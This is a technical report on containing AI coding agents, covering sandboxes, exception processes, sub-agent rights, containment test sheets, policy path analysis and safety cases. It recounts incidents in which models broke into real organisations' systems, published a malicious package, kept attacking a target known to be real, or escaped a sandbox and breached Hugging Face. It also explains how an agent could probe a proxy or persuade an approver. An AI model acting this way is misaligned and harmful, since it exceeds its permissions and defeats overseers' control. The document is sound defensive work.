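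| No production credentials | Credentials stored elsewhere, and a role that AWS does not allow to read them | AWS, or a login that can change the role's limits |

The host runs only this agent, so an escape would not expose another project. It would still be serious, because the agent could then use the repository token and send any request to the destinations the firewall allows. These include the model's provider, which the runtime on the host has to call. With an attacker's key, the agent could leak data through the provider, as happened with Cowork, so a team with especially sensitive code should run a second proxy on the firewall's machine to check requests.

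Firecracker suits this design, but a product built on it may include an outdated version, so the team has to track Firecracker's releases and replace the supplied version when necessary. If the team already uses Amazon's managed containers, Nitro Sandboxes could supply the microVM, and their lack of GPU access would not matter to a build agent.

The team starts one microVM for each task and deletes it afterwards, so a harmful file can't survive into the next task. The team can also borrow Wang and Zheng's idea of changing the limits between stages, but enforce the change from outside the microVM. Once the agent has installed its packages, the runtime makes the host's proxy block access to the registry for the rest of the task. Code in those packages therefore can't use the registry during the tests, even if it runs as root in the guest. If the agent later needs another package, it must either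 start again in a new microVM or ask for an exception.

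## Changing the limits and granting exceptions

Suppose the build agent needs another package during its tests, but the host's proxy has already blocked the package registry. A person or a program has to decide whether to reopen access. That decision changes the agent's limits, so whoever or whatever makes it is part of the system that enforces them.

Let C be the set of actions the policy allows, and let E be every action the exception process would allow if somebody persuaded it. The agent's real ceiling is:

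C ∪ E

A stricter policy shrinks only C. E stays small if the exception process can only reopen the registry for ten minutes, even if the agent gets every exception it requests. But if the process can run any command outside the sandbox, E includes everything the user's account can do.

E also includes everything an exception makes possible. Anthropic points out that an agent without file limits could easily escape its sandbox and gain network access. If a file controls the network rules, permission to write to it can therefore let the agent contact any address.

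A trace of what the agent can write to can miss all this, because the agent doesn't need write access to a process it can persuade. The team should also start the trace from everything the agent can ask for.

### Exceptions for single commands

Claude Code's privileged process decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, so work can continue when a command can't run inside it. When the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent may retry it outside if the user approves. Anthropic's documentation also describes a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox.

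This design fails when somebody gets the process or the user to approve a request that should be refused. The agent writes the command and often the explanation too, so the user judges the request on evidence the agent supplied. Some users can't judge it at all, so Anthropic built the first version of Cowork without a process that could grant an exception.

An approval can also go out of date. The operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after the user approves it, and the approval remains in effect.

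A classifier can replace most of users' approval clicks. The one in Claude Code's auto mode blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. It also misses some overeager actions, so Anthropic treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

Users don't always know which process is deciding. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic review that users could barely see or control. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Users could turn off this hidden review only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. Michael and Roesner could examine these products only from outside, and the products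 change quickly.

### What the approval figures measure

When Claude Code launched, it let the agent read files freely but asked the user before every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic says that users tired of the prompts within weeks, and that they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate shows that users rarely refused the agent's requests, but not how often they should have. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. Users who approve 930 refuse 70, and those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none. The approval rate alone would prove that users approved harmful requests only if more than 7% of requests were harmful. A better test would plant harmful requests and count how many of them users approved, but Anthropic reports no such count.

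The company then added an operating-system sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. A mistake on one of those may matter more, since many of them presumably ask for something the sandbox forbids. The better argument for the sandbox is that nobody has to judge the commands that run inside it.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, possibly because they are better at noticing when it goes off track. But interrupting works only if there is time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

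### Policies fixed when the sandbox starts

A team can instead remove the exception process, as OpenShell does for files. NVIDIA says that neither the agent, the user at the command line nor a policy reload can change the file policy while the sandbox is running, so E is empty for file access until somebody builds a new sandbox.

A fixed policy becomes a problem when it turns out to be too narrow. If the build agent needs one more folder 20 minutes into a test run, the team has to rebuild the sandbox and may have to repeat the 20 minutes. After this happens a few times, the team will be tempted to start with a policy that is too broad, which they also can't tighten during the session without rebuilding the sandbox.

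If the agent can ask the runtime for a new sandbox and supply the policy for it, the agent can change its limits by rebuilding, even when the current sandbox's policy is locked.

OpenShell's network rules, by contrast, can be updated on a running sandbox with a single command and no restart, according to NVIDIA. That would suit the case of the build agent's missing package, but an agent that could run the command could change its own limits, so the team has to allow the command only from the host.

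### Settings that only an administrator can change

By default, Claude Code saves a developer's choice of sandbox mode in the project's local settings. An organisation can override that choice with managed settings, which Anthropic provides for enforcing the sandbox on every developer. A sample file from the security company Cato Networks turns the sandbox on, blocks commands if the sandbox can't start, and prevents retries outside it. The file also stops users from switching off permission checks. For Cowork, administrators can list the folders that users may share with the agent.

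This takes the decision away from a tired user in the middle of a task. But a developer who needs access to a new destination has to wait for an administrator, who may know little about the project. A mistake in the file also affects every machine, so Cato Networks advises trying the file on a test machine first. Anyone who steals the administrator's login can loosen the limits on every machine.

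A managed setting has no effect on an agent that can replace Claude Code with an altered copy or start another program that ignores the setting, so the agent still must not have write access to the runtime.

| Design | Who can raise the ceiling | Cost in use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for single commands | anyone who can persuade the user or the deciding process | frequent prompts, or automatic review | somebody approves a harmful command |
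| Policy fixed at creation | anyone who can start a new sandbox with a different policy | rebuilding and repeated work | the first policy is too broad and stays in force |
| Central settings | an administrator | waiting, and one rule for many projects | a mistake or stolen login affects every machine |

The build agent's team combines them. The hypervisor's settings fix which files the agent can reach for the life of the microVM. A developer can grant one kind of exception, which reopens the registry for a named package for ten minutes, after which the host's proxy closes it automatically. Central settings rule out every other exception, including any that would provide production credentials. An agent that persuades a developer to grant an exception can therefore obtain at most a package it shouldn't have, inside a microVM that the team will soon delete.

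### Handing a test run to a sub-agent

An agent can also grant rights to another agent, called a sub-agent, by handing it part of a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that the sub-agent receive only those of its parent's rights that its own task needs. For high-stakes work, those rights should last only as long as the task. A separate permission should determine which rights an agent may pass on, because an agent may be able to use a right without being able to judge who else should have it. The paper does not test these rules.

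Suppose the build agent wants a sub-agent to run the tests and report the failures.

| Right | Build agent | Test sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code | read and write its own copy | read and write a second copy |
| Package registry | read, until it has installed the packages | none |
| Code repository | read, submit proposals | none |
| Upload test builds | yes | none |
| Start other sub-agents | yes, for tests only | none |
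| Time limit | 15:00, when the task ends | 30 minutes, or 15:00 if that comes first |

The handover takes five steps:

1. The build agent asks the runtime on the host for a test sub-agent.
2. The runtime compares the request with the build agent's own rights and refuses anything outside them, applying the same intersection rule as a cloud permissions boundary.
3. The host starts a second microVM with a copy of the code and the installed packages, and gives it no network rules or credentials.
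4. The host sets a timer. If the build agent asks for 30 minutes at 14:40, the sub-agent gets 20.
5. When the tests finish or the time runs out, the host collects the report and deletes the microVM.

The second microVM is necessary because the build agent has sudo in the first. A sub-agent in that first microVM could become root and read the build agent's files, and the host's proxy would add the repository token to the sub-agent's requests. OpenShell gives each sandbox its own policy, and NVIDIA says that granting a permission to one doesn't affect any other. Sandboxes share credentials only if somebody configures them to.

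Anthropic warns that developers may trust a sub-agent's output more than raw tool output because it came from their own system. But a malicious package can print instructions during a test, and the sub-agent may repeat them in its report. The runtime can reduce this risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as each test's name and whether it passed, though an attacker may still control a test's name.

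To revoke the sub-agent's rights early, the host cuts off the microVM and cancels any credentials issued for it. The host can do both without the sub-agent's cooperation and without anyone searching for each process by hand, as the university laboratory did when it missed an agent. If the host stops the build agent, it must stop the sub-agent too, so it has to record which agent started which. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want a system to cancel tokens along the whole chain when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. Revocation can't recall data that an agent has already sent.

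Designers often neglect revocation. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 published permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of the six allowed this only between sessions. In Cowork, one of the products they tried, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder once it had been granted. New sessions started without that access, but reopening the old session restored it.

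### Choosing permissions for each task

The test sub-agent's needs are easy to list, but an office agent may get a different request every few minutes, and nobody wants to write a policy for each. Noyan (September 2026) tested a way to automate the choice of policy in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

The design grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit on the permissions available to the agent's department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task.

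Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. The classifier was trained on 500 tasks, and the other 100 were used for testing. Each permission was worth one, two or three points depending on its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points, and a design's score was the share of those points it removed.

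| Checks in use | Risk points removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, with the combination rules | 84.4% | 23% |

Nearly all of the reduction in permissions came from the classifier, which suggests that a job title is a poor guide to what one task needs. But the score also counts permissions that a task needed and lost, so a design that refused everything would score 100%. The two columns therefore have to be read together. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were needed) had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings tested met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came close to the first condition at its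 loosest setting, where 10% of tasks lost a needed permission, but its precision fell to about 0.70.

The combination rules had no effect in the test because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. With the classifier removed, the rules cut the risk points of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan suggests checking for the second permission while the task runs, but did not test this.

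Every task in the study was harmless, so the results don't show how the classifier would behave under attack. The classifier relies entirely on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it would grant too much access if an attacker altered that description. The description is therefore part of the enforcement mechanism, so it should come directly from the user before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Even then, a user who pastes in a stranger's prompt, as the employee did in Anthropic's exercise, could give the classifier a reason to grant access to credentials.

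### Who should enforce what

A single team may not control every part of an agent's system. Guidance that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 divides the work among three parties:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | limit permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, and check each tool call before it runs |
| Organisation that deploys it | adapt the limits to its own setting, decide which requests need fresh authorisation, and avoid broad rights on the host |
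| Cloud platform | supply isolated environments with restricted files and network access |

Whoever controls the product that people use is responsible for isolating the agent. This is the agent's developer if it sells the finished product, and otherwise the deploying organisation and the cloud platform. The developer should also build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should be able to halt the agent and reverse its effects.

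The build agent's team is the deploying organisation, and it also has the platform's duties because it runs its own server. The team might weaken its supplier's good sandbox by adding a broad exception list.

The guidance would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent's record shows that it is reliable. This recommendation needs caution because a good record on routine work doesn't show how the agent will respond to planted instructions, and an agent that can earn looser limits has some influence over them. The guidance also covers only agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, not those that work as built but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent could behave well until approval was no longer required. A person should therefore make any change to the requirements, and relax them only for actions the team can undo.

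### When narrow limits stop useful work

Noyan's results offer an argument against narrow limits. If 23 of every 100 tasks lack a permission they need, the agent either fails at those tasks or sends somebody 23 requests for exceptions. Those requests could bring back the fatigue that the limits were meant to avoid. Users who tire of a limit may also switch it off. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Michael and Roesner note that this mode lacks even an automatic reviewer.

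The two kinds of error aren't equally harmful, however, because a missing permission delays a task, while an unnecessary one stays available to anyone who can mislead the agent. A limit also doesn't have to restrict everything equally. The build agent needs no approval for what it does inside its microVM, because the hypervisor and the proxy confine any damage. Anthropic makes the same argument for running Claude Code unattended in a container, and the drop in approval prompts after it added the sandbox supports that argument.

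This reply works best when an agent can do its job on a copy. An agent that repairs live systems must be able to change them, so a boundary around its commands can't prevent every harmful change. Its team has to rely more on narrow permissions at each service, backups the agent can't delete, and approval for the few irreversible actions.

Better-designed permissions can also reduce the conflict. Many of the classifier's excess grants in Noyan's study involved a single permission to read databases, which covered both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting that permission would let an agent read harmless data without giving it access to sensitive data. In another trial, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list, and the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%.

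The build agent's team can find such cases in its record of exceptions. If developers reopen the registry for the same package every week, the team should add that package to the microVM's starting image so the agent no longer has to ask. If nobody has used an exception for months, the team can remove it.

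## Testing whether the ceiling holds

The build agent's team has a written design with a microVM for each task, a proxy on the host, a firewall on another machine, and limits at the repository and at AWS. Suppose a tester from outside the team has to judge whether the running system matches that design.

The tester starts as root in the guest. The build agent already has sudo there, and with any other agent, starting as root avoids having to establish whether it could become root. The tester types the commands instead of asking the model to, as Red Hat's testers did, so the model can't refuse.

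The procedure has four steps:

1. List the changes the agent must not be able to make. Most come from the enforcing parts in the trace: the policy file, the runtime, the project settings, the hypervisor's settings, the rules of the proxy and the firewall, the permissions of each credential, and whatever the update service installs.
2. Choose a harmless attempt at each. The tester writes an empty file instead of altering a policy, contacts the team's own test server instead of a stranger's, and tries to read a dummy credential.
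3. Make the same attempt from a place where it should succeed. If the test server has crashed, it will receive nothing from the guest, and the result will look like a working firewall.
4. Make the attempt for real and record the result from outside the guest.

The tester puts a different random number in each attempt, then looks for those numbers in the records of the host, the proxy and the outside services rather than in the guest's logs, which root could have altered.

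### A test sheet for the build agent

The tester makes the first five attempts, and the ninth and tenth, as root in the guest.

| | Attempt | Expected result | Where to observe it | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a marked file to every disk and folder in view | The file appears only on the guest's own disk | Host's file system | The host shares a folder with the agent |
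| 2 | Add a harmless hook to the guest's copy of the project settings, then start a session | The hook does not run on the host | Host's process log | The agent can act as builder |
| 3 | Contact the test server without the proxy, over TCP, UDP and IPv6 | Nothing arrives | Test server | A second route out exists |
| 4 | Ask the proxy to contact the test server | The proxy refuses | Proxy's log and test server | A rule is missing, or the proxy only logs violations |
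| 5 | Send the repository a request with a second test account's key | The proxy refuses it or replaces the key | That account's activity record | The agent could send code to a stranger's account |
| 6 | Contact the test server from the host | The firewall blocks it | Firewall's log and test server | An agent that escaped could contact anyone |
| 7 | From the host, change a test project directly, using a token with the agent's permissions | The repository service refuses | Repository's audit log | Only the proxy protects the live code |
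| 8 | From the host, use the agent's AWS role to read a dummy production credential | AWS refuses | AWS's audit log | The role's limits are missing or too wide |
| 9 | Request a package after the install stage, and again after an exception has expired | The proxy refuses both times | Proxy's log | Temporary access does not end |
| 10 | Put a marked package in the guest's cache, then run the host's update service | The host does not install it | Host's package list | The agent can supply the host's software |

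Checks 6 to 8 start from the host because one layer can hide a fault in another. If the tester tried to change the repository directly from the guest, the proxy would refuse the request before it reached the repository service, and the tester wouldn't learn whether the token was too powerful.

At the end, the tester deletes every log in the guest. If the team can't then reconstruct all ten attempts from other records, it is keeping its evidence where the agent can destroy it.

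The team should repeat the whole sheet after any change to the design. Checks 1 and 3 are quick enough to run whenever a microVM starts. The university laboratory checked its containment rules continuously from outside the guests. Rashidi describes SandboxEval, which already automates some of this work. It probes an AI evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs untrusted code.

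### A boundary that nobody had built

The third check would have caught a serious fault at Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into fictional systems on a private network. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments.

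Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and they didn't have to break out of anything. The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, since the models took real systems for part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 machines. Another recognised that its target was real and kept attacking it.

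The earliest incident dated from April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs during them. Trying to connect from each test machine to a harmless outside server would have revealed the fault before the first run, because the connection would have succeeded. Writing down the expected result would also have forced the two companies to agree on it.

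Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute for a direct test. With six such runs in 141,006, a reviewer who picked 300 at random would have had about a 99% chance of seeing none of them. Transcripts also show harm only after the model has found the open route and used it, whereas a direct test needs only one connection from each environment.

OpenAI found a similar fault much faster. In September 2026 one of its models reached the internet during training because of a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, which raised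 an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence, since the monitors' designers already knew about the incident. In both cases the alert came after the escape, so monitoring can shorten a containment failure but doesn't replace checking that the boundary exists.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the tester gives the agent 300 varied tasks and it never gets past a limit. Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 without a failure is:

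(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p, the chance of a breach in each trial, were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be about 4.9%. Statisticians usually exclude values of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, and solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.99%. For other numbers of clean trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of the upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Average failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
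|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

The true failure rate may be zero, but 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a rate of 100 failures in 10,000 actions. If each failure could delete a database, that result offers little reassurance.

The calculation requires the trials to resemble the agent's real work and to be independent. Making the same forbidden request 300 times counts as only one trial, because the proxy will apply the same rule each time.

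An agent that searches for weaknesses breaks the independence assumption more seriously. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible requests gets past the proxy. A tester who sends 300 random requests has a 97% chance of finding none of them. But an agent can read each refusal and adjust its next request, so it might find one on its twentieth attempt. It can then reuse that request every time, and so can any agent it shares the request with. The failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to nearly 100%, although the proxy hasn't changed. The bound is therefore useful for an agent's random mistakes, but almost useless for an agent that is looking for a way out.

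To test limits against an agent that searches for ways around them, a team needs people or models to do the searching. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Outsiders can search too. According to Rashidi, contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents the organisers had chosen as targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required each attack to work through ordinary use of the agent and to cross a security boundary, so just persuading a model to give a bad answer didn't count.

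A search that finds nothing is evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and access, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The team should therefore record how long the searchers worked and which models they used, and repeat the search when a more capable model replaces the agent's current one.

### Searching the policy for paths

Policy analysis covers cases that no tester thought to try. A program reads the rules and searches for any sequence of steps that leads from the agent to a forbidden right. It automates the tracing procedure using the machine's actual policy and files, so it can't miss a relation recorded there.

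Chen, Li and Mao (2009), in *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, built a tool of this kind, VulSAN, and used it to compare SELinux and AppArmor. The tool works in four stages:

1. It collects the mandatory policy, the ordinary file permissions and the list of running programs, and turns them into logical facts.
2. It describes each process an attacker might control by its user ID, its group ID and its SELinux domain or AppArmor profile. An attack scenario sets the starting processes and the goal. For example, the attacker might start with any program that accepts network connections and aim to load a kernel module.
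3. From each process it can reach, the tool looks at every program the process may run and works out what user ID and domain would result. Each step carries the name of the program that the attacker would have to compromise.
4. It keeps only the minimal paths. If compromising the web server is enough, a path that needs the web server and the mail server adds nothing.

The fewer and longer the paths, the better the protection. Chen and colleagues applied the tool to Linux distributions of the time with similar services running. For a remote attacker who wanted to load a kernel module, they counted these minimal paths:

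| System | Paths through one program | Paths through two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

Ubuntu had seven paths through one program with ordinary file permissions alone, and turning on its SELinux policy removed just one. The policy left most of the exposed services unconfined. Fedora used the same mechanism with a tighter policy and did much better.

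The comparison shows that a defender learns little from the name of the mechanism and has to examine the policy that ships with it. It doesn't show whether AppArmor or SELinux is better, because the policies date from 2008 and ranking systems by the number of paths assumes that all programs are equally hard to compromise, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is questionable.

An agent with a command line is closer to the paper's third scenario, in which an attacker already has an account on the machine. In that scenario, the tool found 19 paths through a single program under AppArmor and 21 under SELinux. All of them went through programs that run as root no matter who starts them. A launcher that sets no_new_privs would close these particular paths.

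The search also has to include ordinary permissions. When Chen and colleagues left them out of the Ubuntu analysis, five false paths appeared. One went through the database server. SELinux did not confine that server, but it ran under an account that had no right to load modules.

The build agent's team could use the same method on any SELinux policy that confines the agent. The neverallow lines check one rule at a time, so they would miss a route through another program. Suppose a backup service is allowed to write to the runtime's policy file to restore it, and also runs a script from the workspace. No rule lets the agent write to that file, so the policy compiles. But the agent can edit the script to make the backup service change the file. A path search finds this route in two steps. Each of the 2009 analyses took less than ten minutes on a laptop, after up to ten minutes of collecting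 facts, so the team could run one whenever the policy changes.

Like the trace, policy analysis assumes that the kernel itself works correctly.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Researchers can formally verify the kernel itself. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it handles basic jobs such as memory and communication and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, small enough to examine completely. Researchers finished the first proof in 2009 and have extended it since.

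The proof compares the kernel's code with a specification, a precise description of what each system call may do. If B stands for the set of all possible behaviours, the main theorem is:

B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

The proof shows that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, whatever requests programs make and in whatever order. This rules out whole classes of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A computer checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to rely on mathematicians to spot errors in it.

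Under a second theorem, on integrity, a program can change only what a given policy lets it change, provided the rights on the machine match that policy at the start. The theorem also covers attempts that a test sheet leaves out.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The processor and memory behave as the researchers' model describes.
- The start-up code and the small parts written in assembly language are correct.
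- Devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy, or hardware such as an IOMMU confines them.
- The initial rights really do match the policy.

The proofs also don't rule out leaks through timing. They apply only to particular processors and settings, so a defender has to compare the machine in use with the list of verified configurations.

The build agent needs Linux, which could run as a guest on seL4. The proof would then cover seL4 but not the drivers, the egress proxy or the program that emulates the guest's devices. A flaw in one of those would give the agent only the rights that component held, though the proxy's rights would still be a considerable gain. And if the policy mistakenly gave the guest access to the memory that held the guest's limits, seL4 would allow that access.

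### Patch delay

Most teams rely on software without such a proof, and a system can pass every check on the sheet while running a hypervisor with a published flaw. For every part that enforces the ceiling, the team should therefore track the patch delay, the number of days between a security fix's release and its installation.

Suppose Firecracker's developers release a fix on 1 March, the sandbox product that uses Firecracker adopts it on 20 March, and the team installs the new version on 24 March. The delay is 23 days, and the team caused only four of them. Installing updates faster would hardly help, so the team would have to press the supplier, replace the component or change products. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found delays of this kind in Arrakis and E2B.

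An average can hide a single fix that never arrived, so the team should also record the age of the oldest missing fix. The team might decide in advance that the host will not start new microVMs if a fix for an escape flaw has been missing for more than a week.

The days before a fix exists also count, although the team can't shorten them. Several entries at Pwn2Own used flaws that had already been reported to the agent's maker, which shows that different people can find the same flaw independently. Patching quickly can't help against a flaw that nobody has reported, such as the one OpenAI's models used to escape their test environment before they reached Hugging Face.

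### Safety cases for containment

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Under the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopts, the argument must be convincing, understandable and valid. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible, but it still wants an argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It says a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

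For the build agent, one small part of the case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot read production credentials |
| Reasons | The credentials are not on the host, AWS refuses the agent's role, and nothing the agent can alter controls that role |
| Evidence | Check 8, the trace, and a review of the policies on individual AWS resources |
| Assumptions | AWS enforces its own rules, and no administrator's login is stored on the host |
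| What would reopen it | A new credential, a new role, or a change to the runtime |

A reviewer can challenge any row. For example, they may know that an administrator sometimes logs in to AWS from the host, which would make the second assumption false even if all ten checks had passed.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for making such arguments about the training of its most capable models. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports what they ask of containment and the monitoring around it:

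- Developers should repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research systems that host it and the outer network boundary, using versions of the model still in training, and close the gaps they find. A safety analysis should come first.
- They should also attack every service that the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- They should keep the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in storage that allows each record to be written only once.
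- Live monitoring should catch nearly all harmful actions, alert a person on duty, and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

The first two requests deal with the searching agent, and the second reflects what the Hugging Face incident showed about shared services. But the guidelines don't cover deployment, whether internal or public. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November it had also decided to train its most capable models without live internet access, and it said the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

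The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's objections, which also applies to much simpler agents, is that an attempt to get past a limit should count as an incident even if the limit holds or the model abandons the attempt. The build agent's proxy already logs each request it refuses. A run of refusals may come from a misconfigured tool or from an agent partway through a search for a way past the limit, and the team can only find out which by investigating before an attempt succeeds.
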